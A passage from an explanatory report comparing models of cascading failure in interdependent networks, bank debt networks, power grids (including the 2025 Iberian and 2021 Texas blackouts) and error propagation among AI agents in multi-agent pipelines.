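The process would have stopped if slightly fewer nodes had failed at the start. Buldyrev and colleagues calculate that, for two random networks with an average of k links per node, at least 2.4554/k of the nodes must survive the initial failure for any to still work at the end. With k = 4, that is 61%. As the surviving share falls past this threshold, the share of nodes still working at the end drops abruptly from about 31% to zero. A single network with k = 4 needs only 25% of its nodes to survive, and its main cluster shrinks smoothly to nothing as the surviving share falls to that limit.

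Hubs help a single network withstand random failures, but they make a pair of interdependent networks more fragile. A hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other, so it can fail even when most of its neighbours are working. If the average number of links stays the same, a network with more hubs also has more nodes with few links, and those are the first to be cut off.

*Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) models two networks, A and B, in which only some of the nodes depend on the other network. If all of B depends on A, and both have the same, sufficiently high average number of links, the collapse is abrupt when more than about 21% of A depends on B. Below that share the collapse is gradual, although failures still pass back and forth between the networks. Reducing dependence further keeps making the pair sturdier, so 21% is not the best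 level of dependence.

The boundary can vanish when links are short. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) studies square lattices, where each node connects only to its neighbours. Any dependence between two such lattices makes their collapse abrupt. A single lattice keeps its main cluster until about 41% of its nodes fail, while two fully dependent lattices lose theirs after about 17%.

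Some links between networks do help. *Percolation on interacting networks with feedback-dependency links* (Dong, Tian and colleagues, 2013) models a pair of networks with both dependency links and ordinary connections, which give a node another way to stay attached to the main cluster. More ordinary connections between the networks made the pair sturdier at every strength of dependence. Counting both kinds simply as "links" would mix two opposite effects, and the result could be a minimum, a maximum or a flat line, depending on the mixture. The sandpile model of Brummitt and colleagues differs from this one in the same way, because a link between its networks also gives surplus load somewhere to go.

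### Banks that share their losses

Debts between banks can absorb a failure as well as spread it. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, model banks that lend to one another and also owe money to senior creditors, such as depositors, whom they must pay first. The safest pattern of lending depends on whether a loss exceeds the whole system's spare cash.

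Suppose six banks each expect an income of 20 and owe 18 to senior creditors. Each bank also owes 20 to other banks and is owed 20 by them. This leaves each bank with 2 in spare cash, or 12 across all six.

Now one bank loses 7. It uses up its own 2 and pays its fellow banks 5 less than it owes. If it borrowed equally from all the others, each loses 1 and can cover it. If the debts form a ring, a single creditor loses all 5. That bank defaults and passes on a loss of 3, the next defaults and passes on 1, and the one after that absorbs it.

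If the bank loses 15 instead, the spare cash of all six can't cover it. All six default in both the fully connected system and the ring. But if the banks form two separate groups of three, only the group with the loss defaults. The depositors of the bank that was hit then bear 9 of the loss, compared with 3 in the other two systems.

| Defaults among six banks | Loss of 7 | Loss of 15 |
|---|---|---|
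| All lend to all | 1 | 6 |
| Ring | 3 | 6 |
| Two separate groups of three | 3 | 3 |

Acemoglu and colleagues prove the general result for banks of equal size with large enough debts to one another. When losses are below the limit set by the banks' total spare cash, full connection is the most stable pattern and the ring is the least. When losses are above it, both patterns are the least stable, and a system whose parts are only weakly tied to each other does better. If several losses occur at once, the limit applies to their sum. Two losses of 7 total 14, which is above the limit, so they bring down the whole fully connected system, though it easily withstands one.

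The better pattern then depends on what the owner fears. If the only possible losses are 7 and 15, full connection gives fewer defaults on average as long as fewer than 40% of losses are 15. An owner who mainly wants to avoid losing all six banks should choose the separate groups, however rare the large losses are. This supports dividing a system into groups, but moderate links spread evenly over all the banks may not have the same effect.

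The switch is sudden because a borrower pays its debts in full until it can't, so spare cash absorbs small losses, but large ones spread to its lenders. Where effects simply add up, good and bad shocks cancel in the same way whatever the pattern of connections. Acemoglu and colleagues note that a ring is then as stable as any other network whose members are all equally connected. The switch becomes gradual if banks can raise cash by selling off part of their long-term projects.

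*Financial Networks and Contagion* (Elliott, Golub and Jackson, 2014) models firms that own shares in one another and distinguishes two meanings of "more connected". Diversification is the number of other firms that each firm has a stake in. Integration is how much of a firm's value depends on those stakes. The risk of cascades does not steadily rise or fall as either one increases.

Diversification works somewhat like the number of links in Watts's model. When each firm has very few partners, failures can't spread far. More partners connect the firms into one network through which a cascade can travel. When each firm has even more partners, each stake is so small that one partner's failure does little harm.

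Integration makes a firm depend more on other firms' assets and less on its own. Suppose two firms each own an asset worth 100 and swap equal shares in them. A firm fails if its holdings fall below 70, and bankruptcy destroys whatever remains of its own asset. Now suppose the first firm's asset loses half its value.

- With 10% swapped, the first firm holds 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55 and fails. The second still holds 90 and survives.
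- With 35% swapped, the first firm holds 67.5 and fails. Its asset becomes worthless, which leaves the second firm with 65, so it fails too.
- With 45% swapped, the firms hold 72.5 and 77.5, and both survive.

The middle level of integration is the worst here, because the first firm is still exposed enough to its own asset to fail, and the second is exposed enough to the first to fail too. A larger shock changes the ranking. If the first asset loses all its value, swapping 45% brings down both firms, while swapping 10% brings down only one.

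### Agents that react to old news

One engineering study, *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems* (Liu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), does find that a middle degree of connection is best. It models robots or other machines that must agree on a meeting time. Each agent keeps adjusting its proposed time towards its neighbours' proposals, which it learns only after a delay, τ. Random disturbances also shift its proposal. An agent fails if its proposal strays too far from the group average.

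With weak links, an agent drifts away and the others are slow to pull it back. With strong links, it reacts hard to proposals that are already out of date, overshoots and sets off further corrections. For each pattern of disagreement in the group, Liu and colleagues show that the size of the swings depends on

f(x) = cos x / (2x(1 − sin x)),

where x is the delay multiplied by an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the network pulls that pattern back together. The function is very large when x is near zero, falls to a minimum of about 1.53 at x ≈ 0.74, and grows without limit as x approaches π/2 ≈ 1.57. For a given delay and level of noise, no wiring can push the swings below the floor that this minimum sets.

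In a fully connected group with links of unit strength, x is the number of agents times τ. With τ = 0.05, the formula gives a variance for each agent's deviation that is about 6% lower with 15 agents than with 10. Compared with the same 10-agent group, the variance is about 7% higher with 20 agents and six times as high with 30. Above 31 agents, the group no longer settles. The strength of the links matters as much as their number, so a group of 30 with links half as strong would be back near the minimum variance.

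Liu and colleagues then asked how much one agent's failure raises the risk for the rest, measuring risk as the average of the worst 10% of deviations. On a line of 20 agents, the risk was highest near the failed agent and faded quickly with distance. On a complete graph, the risk was the same for every remaining agent. Between these extremes, adding connections did not always reduce the risk. This is because, with a delay, tighter coupling can make agents' deviations move together and raise the risk close to the failure.

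This is a real optimum at a middle degree of connection, but it concerns the size of swings around an average, not the number of agents a cascade reaches. It also requires both a delay and repeated adjustment. In a pipeline where each agent writes once and passes its work on, agents don't make the repeated corrections that could overshoot.

The table sets these models beside the linked sandpiles.

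| Model | Assumption that produces the shape | Risk as links or coupling increase |
|---|---|---|
| Simple contagion (Xie and colleagues) | Each link is a separate chance to adopt an error, and none helps to correct it | Never falls |
| Threshold contagion (Watts) | A node fails only when a set share of its neighbours has failed | Low, then high, then low; close to the upper edge, cascades are rare but nearly total |
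| Interdependent networks (Buldyrev and colleagues; Parshani and colleagues) | A node stops when the node it depends on stops | Rises with dependence, and collapse turns from gradual to abrupt |
| Debts between banks (Acemoglu and colleagues) | Links share out a loss until the spare cash is gone | Lowest at full connection for small shocks; highest there for large ones |
| Shares in other firms (Elliott and colleagues) | Stakes in others soften a firm's own losses but bring in theirs | Can rise and then fall, with different effects for the number and the size of stakes |
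| Consensus with delay (Liu and colleagues) | Links pull agents together, but on the basis of old information | Swings shrink, then grow |
| Linked sandpiles (Brummitt and colleagues) | Links between networks carry load away, bring load in and add capacity | Large cascades in one network become rarer, then more common |

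## What do power grid studies find about interconnection?

Power lines between regions let one region cover another's shortages, but they also carry disturbances. Simulations have produced a best size for a grid, but no density of lines that suits grids in general. The best size depends on how reliable the equipment is and how heavily one weighs very large blackouts. The blackouts in Spain and Portugal in 2025 and in Texas in 2021 suggest that how well operators can control a link, and whether it disconnects in time, matter more.

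### How a blackout spreads

In an alternating-current (AC) grid, the voltage at every node rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second. Power flows from nodes where this wave runs slightly ahead to nodes where it lags. Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, use a standard approximation in which the flow from node i to node j is

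(θ_i − θ_j) / X_ij.

Here θ is the position of a node's wave, and X_ij is the line's reactance, which measures how strongly the line opposes the flow. The flows at each node must also add up to what the node generates minus what it uses. When a line trips, meaning that a protective device disconnects it, these equations have a new solution, and the flows across the whole grid shift to match it almost at once.

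In a hypothetical grid of four substations, A generates 100 MW and D uses all of it. The power can travel through B or through C. Lines A–B and C–D have a reactance of 1, and lines B–D and A–C have a reactance of 2, so the two routes have equal total reactance and carry 50 MW each. If A–B trips, the flow on C–D jumps from 50 to 100 MW, even though the two lines share no substation. If no line can carry more than 55 MW for long, the second route soon trips too, and D loses power.

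In the sandpile model, a toppling node passes grains only to its neighbours. Hines and colleagues show how power grids differ, using a small network in which one node fails. If the neighbour rule applied, the two adjacent nodes would take over its load. Under Kirchhoff's laws, which govern electric currents, the power instead takes a different route, and one of the adjacent nodes is left with no flow.

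The next failure usually takes longer. Wang, Montanari and Motter (2026) explain in *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* that an overloaded line needs tens of seconds to minutes to overheat before it trips, which gives operators time to intervene. They argue that faster kinds of failure are shortening this window as wind and solar power replace heavy turbines.

Hines and colleagues tested how much one can learn about a power grid's vulnerability from a map of its lines. They used 40 areas of the eastern North American grid, with 336 to 1,473 nodes each, plus a standard 300-node test case. They removed up to ten nodes, either at random or by targeting nodes that were well connected, busy, quiet or on many shortest paths. For each removal, they calculated two measures from the map and then simulated the resulting blackout using the electrical equations.

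One of the map measures was connectivity loss, the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach. Its correlation with blackout size was only 0.48 across all runs, and 0.21 for random failures. Many removals that reduced connectivity by less than 10% still led to very large blackouts. Connectivity loss was greatest when the best-connected nodes were removed, but the simulated blackouts were largest when the nodes carrying the most power were removed. Losing ten of these high-load nodes cut off 72% of demand on average, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for ten low-load ones.

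Sandpile simulations on real grid maps warrant caution. Weron and Simonsen studied 19 years of North American blackouts in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, and their results led them to question whether the sandpile is a good model of blackouts. Even models with more electrical detail give different results. In some, blackout sizes follow a power law, while in others a blackout is either very small or engulfs a large part of the grid. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues, 2020) reconciles these results by varying how much overload the lines tolerate and the rules by which overloaded lines fail. The distribution of large blackouts therefore depends on engineering choices as well as on the wiring.

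### Is there a best size?

Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2014), in *Does size matter?*, come closest to finding an interior optimum for grids. They simulated artificial grids of 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 nodes, with about three lines per node at every size. Each simulated day, demand grows slightly and fluctuates, and some lines fail at random. The model then reassigns generation to meet demand. Any line overloaded during this step fails with probability p₁, and the step repeats until no more lines fail. After a blackout, engineers upgrade the lines involved. As in the sandpile, stress builds up slowly and failures release it.

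Carreras and colleagues compared each large grid with the same number of nodes split into separate 100-node grids. The single grid had fewer blackouts because it could draw power from further away when local demand jumped. The average blackout cut off about the same share of demand in both cases, but the 1,600-node grid had many more very large blackouts. Its blackout sizes had a power-law tail, whereas in the separate grids the frequency of blackouts fell exponentially with size.

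The team estimated a cost for each blackout so they could weigh fewer blackouts against a higher chance of very large ones. They multiplied the power lost by the duration and assumed that duration rises in proportion to the power lost, so the cost grows with the square of the loss. On this scale, ten blackouts that each cut off 5% of demand cost a total of 10 × 0.05² = 0.025, while one that cuts off 50% costs 0.25, ten times as much. They defined the best size as the one at which a single grid's total risk was lowest relative to that of the separate small grids.

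| Chance that an overloaded line fails (p₁) | Best size in nodes |
|---|---|
| 7.5% | 230 |
| 3.7% | 332 |
| 2.8% | 449 |
| 1.8% | 656 |
| 0.9% | 1,895 |

The last figure comes from extending a fitted curve, because it lies beyond the largest simulated grid. Across the table, the best size is roughly proportional to 1/p₁, so better equipment justifies a larger grid.

The result depends just as much on the assumption that a blackout's cost rises with the square of the power lost. If cost were proportional to the power lost, the large grid would do better at every size tested, since it had fewer blackouts of the same average size. The optimum exists because Carreras and colleagues penalise a large blackout more than several small ones with the same total loss. That is sensible for a national grid, where a long blackout stops hospitals and trains, but it is a judgement about harm rather than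 a physical result.

In *How the U.S. Power Grid Is Like a Big Pile of Sand* (Nextgov, 2014), Newman says that 500 to 700 nodes gave the best trade-off. The article contrasts this with the western US grid, which has more than 16,000 nodes, ten times as many as the largest simulated grid. The study varied the size of the grid but not the number of lines per node, so it can't identify a best density. It also compared only full connection with complete separation. Carreras and colleagues suggest that weakly coupled regions, each tightly connected inside, might combine the benefits of both, but they did not simulate such a grid. Their suggestion resembles the linked sandpiles of Brummitt and colleagues.

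### When one more line does harm

A new line can overload old ones. In the four-substation example, every line carried 50 MW, within its limit of 55 MW. Adding a line between B and C with a reactance of 1 raises the flow on A–B and C–D to 60 MW, while the other two original lines carry 40 MW and the new one carries 20 MW. A–B and C–D now exceed their limits. Once they trip, all 100 MW must go from A through C and B to D, which overloads every line on that route and leaves D without power.

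Adding a line to a power grid can make the grid work less well. Engineers call this Braess's paradox, after a similar effect in traffic, where a new road can slow everyone down. A new line can also knock generators out of sync. All the generators in an AC grid must turn in step, and they stay in step only if the lines between them are strong enough. *Predicting the occurrence of Braess paradox in the synchronization threshold* (2026) defines a harmful line as one that raises the minimum line strength the network needs to stay in sync. It presents a method for predicting which candidate lines are harmful without a full recalculation for each one.

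Witthaut and Timme (2013), in *Nonlocal failures in complex supply networks by single link additions*, simulate a grid in which one new line causes generators to lose synchronization, and report that networks of this kind typically have at least some places where a new line has this effect. In a real grid, those generators would shut down automatically, which could cause a major outage. *Linear Stability and the Braess Paradox in Coupled Oscillators Networks* (2015) uses the layout of the British grid to reproduce three forms of the Braess paradox, in which adding a line makes a network work worse: heavily loaded lines become more loaded, the network becomes less stable, or both.

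These findings don't give a best number of lines, because the harm depends on which lines are added and where. They also don't fit the idea that early lines help and later ones hurt. The 2015 paper conjectures that the paradox can occur in any system of coupled oscillators with reduced connectivity, so an extra line could do harm in a sparse grid too.

### Power grids and their control networks

A power grid and the communication network that controls it depend on each other. In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, such dependence makes both more fragile. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (Korkali and colleagues, 2014) compared a model of that type with three models that include the physics of power flow. More coupling between power and communication made the grid less vulnerable in all but the most extreme case, a design in which a communication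 failure immediately causes a grid failure.

The two sets of models disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens when a controller fails. If a substation keeps running on its last settings, the communication link provides useful information while it works and does little damage when it stops. If the substation shuts down, each link adds a new way to fail. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) draws the same distinction and lists local control stations and backup power for control equipment among the ways to get the benefit without the fragility. For designers of coupled systems, deciding what a node does when its partner stops responding may be more useful than deciding how many links to include.

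### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 left more than 50 million people without power. It was the first European blackout in which excessive voltage drove the cascade. A panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, published its final report on the blackout in March 2026.

In the half hour before the blackout, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. According to *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), an account by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, operators responded by connecting extra lines inside Spain and cutting exports to France and Portugal. They also set the direct-current (DC) link to France to a constant 1,000 MW, instead of letting its flow vary with conditions.

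These steps stopped the swings. According to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026), operators switched in eleven lines, and the damping of the two oscillations rose from near zero to about 6% and 4%. But there were now more lines with less power on them, and lightly loaded lines push voltage up, so the extra connections worsened the voltage instability.

The table combines findings from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) with the links' trip times from Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025).

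| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation trips near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW trips near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 928 MW trips across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20.5 | The AC link to Morocco trips |
| 12:33:21.5 | The AC lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24.0 | The DC link to France trips, and the Spanish and Portuguese systems collapse |

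Many of the generators that tripped had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the power flow that moves back and forth without doing work. Each loss raised the voltage for the remaining generators and caused more to disconnect. The cascade took seconds because it didn't depend on overloaded lines heating up.

At 12:32, Spain was exporting about 1,500 MW to France, according to Red Eléctrica. The DC link was set at 1,000 MW, which leaves about 500 MW for the AC lines. Protective devices disconnected the AC lines because they detected that the two sides had fallen out of step. The DC link kept exporting for another 2.4 seconds, although the peninsula was already short of power. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) attributes this to the link's constant-power setting.

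France lost only about 7 MW of demand and one nuclear plant, and a small area near the border had brief disruptions. The extract in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026) shows that the panel also linked the loss of the DC connection to voltage violations in France. The rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. On the Iberian side of the cut, the power shortage kept growing and frequency fell further. Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers to match demand to supply, worked as designed but could not stop a cascade driven by voltage.

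When the grid split, Portugal stayed connected to Spain and lost power, although none of its generators had tripped by 12:33:18. According to Bialek (2026), Portugal had no voltage problems of its own and Spain brought it down.

Experts disagree about whether stronger links to France would have helped during the Iberian blackout. Wang and colleagues simulated the European grid after a loss of 1,916 MW in southwestern Spain. Frequency swung by more than 1 Hz in the peninsula but stayed much steadier in France, even while the two were connected. Adding ten high-voltage lines near the border in the simulation sharply reduced the swings in Spain. But ENTSO-E board chair Damian Cortinas told Reuters that doubling the interconnection capacity would not have prevented the blackout or sped up the recovery (The Sun, *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*).

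Cortinas's view fits the evidence better. The simulation by Wang and colleagues starts from a fixed loss of generation, while in the real event rising voltage caused further losses. Red Eléctrica's simulations in *Incidente 28 abril 2025* (2025) included this voltage cascade. With the DC link set to imitate an AC line, more than 12,000 MW still disconnected within five seconds, and Spain still fell out of step. In another run, conventional power plants controlled voltage as Spanish rules require, and the connection to France survived. Red Eléctrica has an interest in blaming the power plants, but the panel's simulations also indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

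The panel reached a similar conclusion about inertia, the tendency of heavy turbines to resist changes in speed. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia would not have kept the peninsula's grid synchronized. Wang and colleagues calculated, however, that four times as much inertia in Spain and Portugal would slow a disturbance to 36% of its original speed.

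The links were useful again after the collapse. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) describes how Spain began its restart with power from France and Morocco. Several attempts to restart parts of Spain from local plants failed, and those areas had to wait for power from neighbouring zones. Red Eléctrica (2025) calls the interconnection crucial to the recovery. This is consistent with Cortinas, because a restart can depend on one link even if a second link wouldn't make it faster.

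### Texas, February 2021

Texas's main grid, run by the operator ERCOT, has by contrast only minimal connections to other grids. During a severe cold spell in February 2021, an average of 34,000 MW of its generation was out of service for more than two days, equal to nearly half of its record winter demand. These figures come from *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), the official inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which oversees grid reliability. Across the wider region, operators deliberately cut off 23,418 MW of demand, the largest such cut in US history.

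Stronger links could have supplied some of the missing power. Wang and colleagues report that a new cable will raise the capacity between Spain and France from 2,800 to 5,000 MW by 2028. A 5,000 MW connection would have replaced at most 15% of the generation ERCOT lost, and only if the grid at the other end had power to spare. Nearby grids may have had little, because the same cold spell hit them. The inquiry also covered MISO and SPP, which operate large grids to the north and east. A useful link would have had to reach regions with different weather.

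More links between grids could not have thawed frozen equipment or secured fuel. Gas-fired power plants need a steady supply of gas, and many gas facilities need electricity, so cutting power to those facilities can shut down more plants. The inquiry's topics for further study, as listed by Holland & Knight (2021), include measures against gas shortages in extreme cold, criteria for identifying gas facilities that should keep their power, and additional links between ERCOT and the eastern, western and Mexican grids.

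The inquiry also saw a use for such links in restarting a grid after a total blackout. According to NBC DFW, the Texas grid came within minutes of an uncontrolled blackout, and having few connections to other grids could have made it harder to restart. Spain could draw on France and Morocco when it had to restart its grid.

Isolation didn't prevent a disaster in Texas, but the only two North American events that cut off more demand happened on large grids. These were the blackouts of August 1996 and August 2003, which Weron and Simonsen put at 30,390 MW and 61,800 MW.

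### Links that can open

Operators can try to keep the benefits of a link while limiting the disturbances that spread through it. One method is controlled islanding, in which they deliberately split a failing grid into parts that can each balance supply and demand.

When a grid splits, each part's ability to meet its own demand depends on how much power was flowing between the parts. Suppose two regions each use 1,000 MW. East generates 1,080 MW and West 920 MW, so 80 MW flows west. In the model of Hines and colleagues, generators in a newly separated area can adjust their output by up to 10%. If the regions separate, West can raise its output to up to 1,012 MW, East can reduce its own, and nobody loses power. If 400 MW had been flowing west, West would have only 600 MW of generation. It could raise this to 660 MW and would have to cut off about a third of its customers' demand.

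Portugal's position was closer to the second case. Spain had been sending it 2,545 MW and had started to reduce this to 2,000 MW a few minutes before the collapse. Disconnecting from Spain early might have kept the voltage problem out of Portugal, but Portugal would have had to replace more than 2,000 MW at once or cut off customers. The connection between Spain and France carried less power relative to the size of the grid on the French side, so France could lose it with little harm.

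Another method is to divide a large grid into segments and connect them with DC links. Equipment at each end converts between AC and DC, so the segments don't have to be synchronized, and operators can choose how much power crosses. In the four-substation example, operators could set a DC link between B and C to zero, which would return every other line to 50 MW, and send power across it only when that helped.

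In simulations by Carreras and colleagues, when an overloaded line had a 3.7% chance of failing, a single grid of more than about 1,000 nodes carried more risk than the same nodes split into separate 100-node grids. At 7.5%, that threshold fell to about 500 nodes. At 1.8% and 0.9%, the single grid still carried less risk at 1,600 nodes. The separate grids could not share power. Controllable links that let them do so while blocking disturbances should lower the risk further, but this is an inference from the simulations and depends on the links working properly in a crisis.

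The Spanish DC link shows how hard that condition can be to meet. Its constant-power setting helped calm the oscillations, but minutes later the same setting made the link draw power from a failing grid. The panel recommended looking for ways to let DC stations keep supporting voltage after power stops flowing.

The evidence from power grids therefore supports links that can be controlled and opened more than it supports any single best density of links. Within one day, Spain's links to France had to export power, export less to reduce the swings, disconnect to protect France, and then help restart Spain. No fixed number of lines would have suited all four tasks. The response also had to be automatic at the critical moment, because the main run of generator trips took only 21 seconds. Spanish operators still had equipment that could have lowered the voltage, but they had to switch it on by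 hand.

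## Do errors among AI agents behave like load, infection or majority pressure?

Errors among AI agents do not behave like load, because they spread by copying. A region that exports power has less of it afterwards, and a sandpile node empties when it topples, but an agent that sends out a wrong figure still has that figure. The tasks that agents hand to one another do behave somewhat like load. Agents seem to adopt claims in a way that falls between infection, where one neighbour is enough, and majority pressure, where the share of neighbours matters. Which of the two it resembles more depends on the claim, the model and the agent's instructions.

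### What the sender keeps

Suppose the writer in the six-agent star believes that a market grew by 40%, when it really grew by 4%, and sends this figure to the four searchers. If all four adopt it, the number of agents holding the wrong figure rises from one to five. In a sandpile, by contrast, a node with four neighbours topples on its fourth grain and passes one grain to each neighbour. The node ends with none, and the total number of grains in the network stays the same.

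Ghosh and Lerman (2012), in *Rethinking Centrality*, call a process conservative if it only moves a fixed total around a network, and non-conservative if the total can change. They illustrate the difference with money. Suppose a person with four neighbours receives $100 and passes on half. If money can only change hands, the person keeps $50, each neighbour gets $12.50, and the total stays at $100. If everyone can print money, the person can keep the $100 and give each neighbour $50, so the total rises to $300. A fifth neighbour would leave the total at $100 in the first case but raise it to $350 in the second. When people can print money, the total stays finite only if the fraction passed to each neighbour is below 1/ρ(A), which is also the limit in simple contagion.

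*Non-Conservative Diffusion and its Application to Social Network Analysis* (2011) argues that this distinction captures what matters in a longer classification by Borgatti, which already separated transfer from duplication. The distinction also matters in practice. Ghosh and Lerman ranked the users of two social media sites by influence, using both a measure that assumes copying and PageRank, Google's original ranking method, which assumes that a fixed total moves. The measure that assumes copying generally matched the users' observed influence better.

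In the sandpile, neighbours with spare capacity end a cascade by storing the grains they receive. Sending an error to the four searchers doesn't divide it among them or remove it from the writer. Each searcher that adopts the wrong figure holds a full copy, which it can pass on at its next turn. A searcher that ignores the figure doesn't help much either, because the writer still believes it and can send it again.

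An agent that checks the figure against a source and rejects it is the closest equivalent to a reservoir, because it stops that copy from spreading. If the agent also sends the evidence back and the writer, the only holder, accepts it, no agent holds the figure any longer. When each of the four searchers has a 50% chance of adopting the figure, an average of two adopt it from the writer. If good checking lowers that chance to 10%, the average falls to 0.4.

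A fifth searcher of the same quality would raise these averages to 2.5 and 0.5. In the sandpile, an extra neighbour also brings extra capacity, which keeps the branching ratio at one. An agent with an extra neighbour gets no better at checking unless that neighbour supplies a useful second opinion. So nothing holds the branching ratio of errors at one, and it can stay at 0.4 in one pipeline and at 2 in another.

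Preventing small cascades in a sandpile leads to larger ones later, but a team of agents can catch every small error without this effect, because a checker that has looked up the true figure can reject the wrong one as easily the tenth time as the first. The exception is an agent that accepts a claim once enough neighbours repeat it. Repetitions then accumulate somewhat like grains of sand, although an agent that passes on a claim also keeps it.

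### What piles up in a pipeline

Tasks do move between agents. When the writer hands a search to the papers agent, the search leaves the writer's list. Review work moves too. Suppose a pipeline has two checkers that can each handle ten drafts an hour and each receive eight. If one stops, its drafts go to the other, whose queue then grows by six drafts an hour because it receives sixteen and can handle only ten.

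Two teams that share their queues can take each other's surplus, but each is also exposed to the other's backlog. The linked sandpiles of Brummitt and colleagues have the same trade-off, so a moderate number of links between the queues might make very large backlogs least likely. This is an extrapolation, and a queue needn't follow the sandpile's rules, since a busy checker can let drafts wait.

Retries fit less well because agents send failed requests again, which increases the total load. If half of all requests fail and agents retry until they succeed, each task takes an average of two attempts. If the extra traffic pushes the failure rate to 80%, the average rises to five, which adds still more traffic.

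An agent's context also has limited capacity. In the experiments by Venkatesh and Cui, each agent had a window of 4,000 tokens and could write up to 1,000, so four full-length messages would fill the window. But text that doesn't fit is usually dropped or kept only in a summary. This reduces the agent's load without adding to a neighbour's, much like the grains that vanish on the way.

Load can also cause errors. The checker with sixteen drafts an hour may start to approve some of them unread, which makes a wrong claim more likely to get through. An extra link could then reduce errors by relieving an overworked checker, but also increase them by giving wrong claims another route. A study that counted only the links would measure only the net effect.

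### Cascades of work among 8 to 512 agents

The largest set of measurements on cascades among agents comes from Venkatesh and Cui, who ran about 400 tasks in question answering, reasoning, coding and planning. They tested team sizes doubling from 8 agents to 512 and seven ways of connecting the agents, including chains, stars, hierarchies and full connection. They repeated each setting five times, for about 98,000 runs. All the agents in a run used the same model, mainly GPT-4o-mini. Larger teams received more tasks so that most agents had something to do.

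Venkatesh and Cui counted everything that agents later did with each original claim. In their worked example, one agent proposes a line of reasoning, a second revises it, a third contradicts it, a fourth refines the revision, and a fifth merges the results. The cascade has size five, even if nothing has gone wrong.

They fitted the sizes with a truncated power law, in which the chance of size x is proportional to

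x^(−α) × e^(−x/x_c).

The first factor produces a heavy tail, and the second cuts it off at sizes well above x_c. Venkatesh and Cui attribute the cutoff to limits on context, tokens and the number of agents. This formula fitted better than a lognormal distribution or a power law with no cutoff. The exponent α was 2.22 for all activity combined, 2.16 for contradictions, 2.28 for delegation, 2.41 for revisions and 2.71 for merges. Across individual combinations of task and wiring, it ranged from 1.82 to 3.07. Planning in a mesh had the heaviest tails, and question answering in a chain had the thinnest.

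A simple branching process with a branching ratio of one has the same exponent as the sandpile, 3/2. Venkatesh and Cui suggest that their agents operate near that ratio, but the simplest such process would produce a much heavier tail than they found.

The fitted curve also doesn't describe the very largest cascades, which matter most for the question of tails. For GPT-4o-mini, the fitted x_c was 57, but the largest cascade contained 1,320 events. With these values, the formula gives a cascade that large a chance of less than one in a trillion. It is clearer that the largest cascades grew with the team. The average size of the largest cascade rose roughly as the number of agents to the power 0.85, so doubling the team made it about 1.8 times as large.

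Large cascades also had too little merging, with agents opening new branches faster than they combined them. A typical cascade had one merge for every 2.7 delegations and contradictions, but the largest 1% had one for every ten. Success peaked at a moderate level of activity, and 68% of the runs with the most activity failed. This peak is for the amount of activity, not the number of links, and hard tasks may well cause both the extra activity and the failures.

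Venkatesh and Cui then tested whether more merging would help. Their program estimates how much disagreement has built up from the length of a cascade, then subtracts the number of merges so far. When the difference exceeds a threshold taken from ordinary runs, it sends agents to merge the latest result of every open branch into one claim. It then broadcasts that claim to the other agents working on the cascade and restarts the count.

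The success rate rose by a relative 2% for question answering in a chain and 12% for planning in densely connected teams. At a success rate of 45%, a relative gain of 12% is five or six percentage points. The tail remained heavy but ended earlier. The links between agents didn't change, so the gain came from what agents did with the branches. The result is promising for productivity, but merging can either reduce errors or spread them. A merge can settle a dispute correctly, but if the merged claim is wrong, the broadcast delivers it to every agent at once.

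### Looking for a critical point

Physicists call the sandpile's drift towards a branching ratio of one "self-organised criticality". In the conference paper *World Model Science*, Song and Cai (2027) looked for this in the errors of single agents during long tasks. The tasks included puzzles, customer service in a simulated shop, household chores in a text world and searches across several documents. At each step, they compared the task state implied by the agent's record with the true state. They defined an avalanche as an unbroken series of steps in which the gap between the two stayed above a fixed threshold.

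In the puzzles, Song and Cai added stress from outside, and the amount of stress predicted which runs would collapse with a score of 0.979, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. In the shop, where stress arose naturally, early stress predicted later failure with a score of only 0.616, and task difficulty predicted it about as well. The strong result from the puzzles isn't evidence of self-organisation, because a self-organising system, such as a sandpile, builds up its own stress.

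Avalanche sizes in the shop fitted a lognormal distribution or a truncated power law better than a pure power law. Errors clustered, but a model in which errors tend to persist from one step to the next explained part of the clustering. Song and Cai conclude that the evidence does not support "a universal or sharply defined critical regime", although they mention power-law behaviour in their abstract. Each run involved only one agent, so they did not test what happens when several agents pass errors to one another.

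Even a clean power law would not point to a sandpile, because much simpler processes produce one. Suppose an error survives each step with probability r, so that the chance of its lasting more than s steps is r^s. This shrinks quickly for any single task. Now pool many tasks, with r spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance becomes the average of r^s over all values of r, which is

1 / (s + 1).

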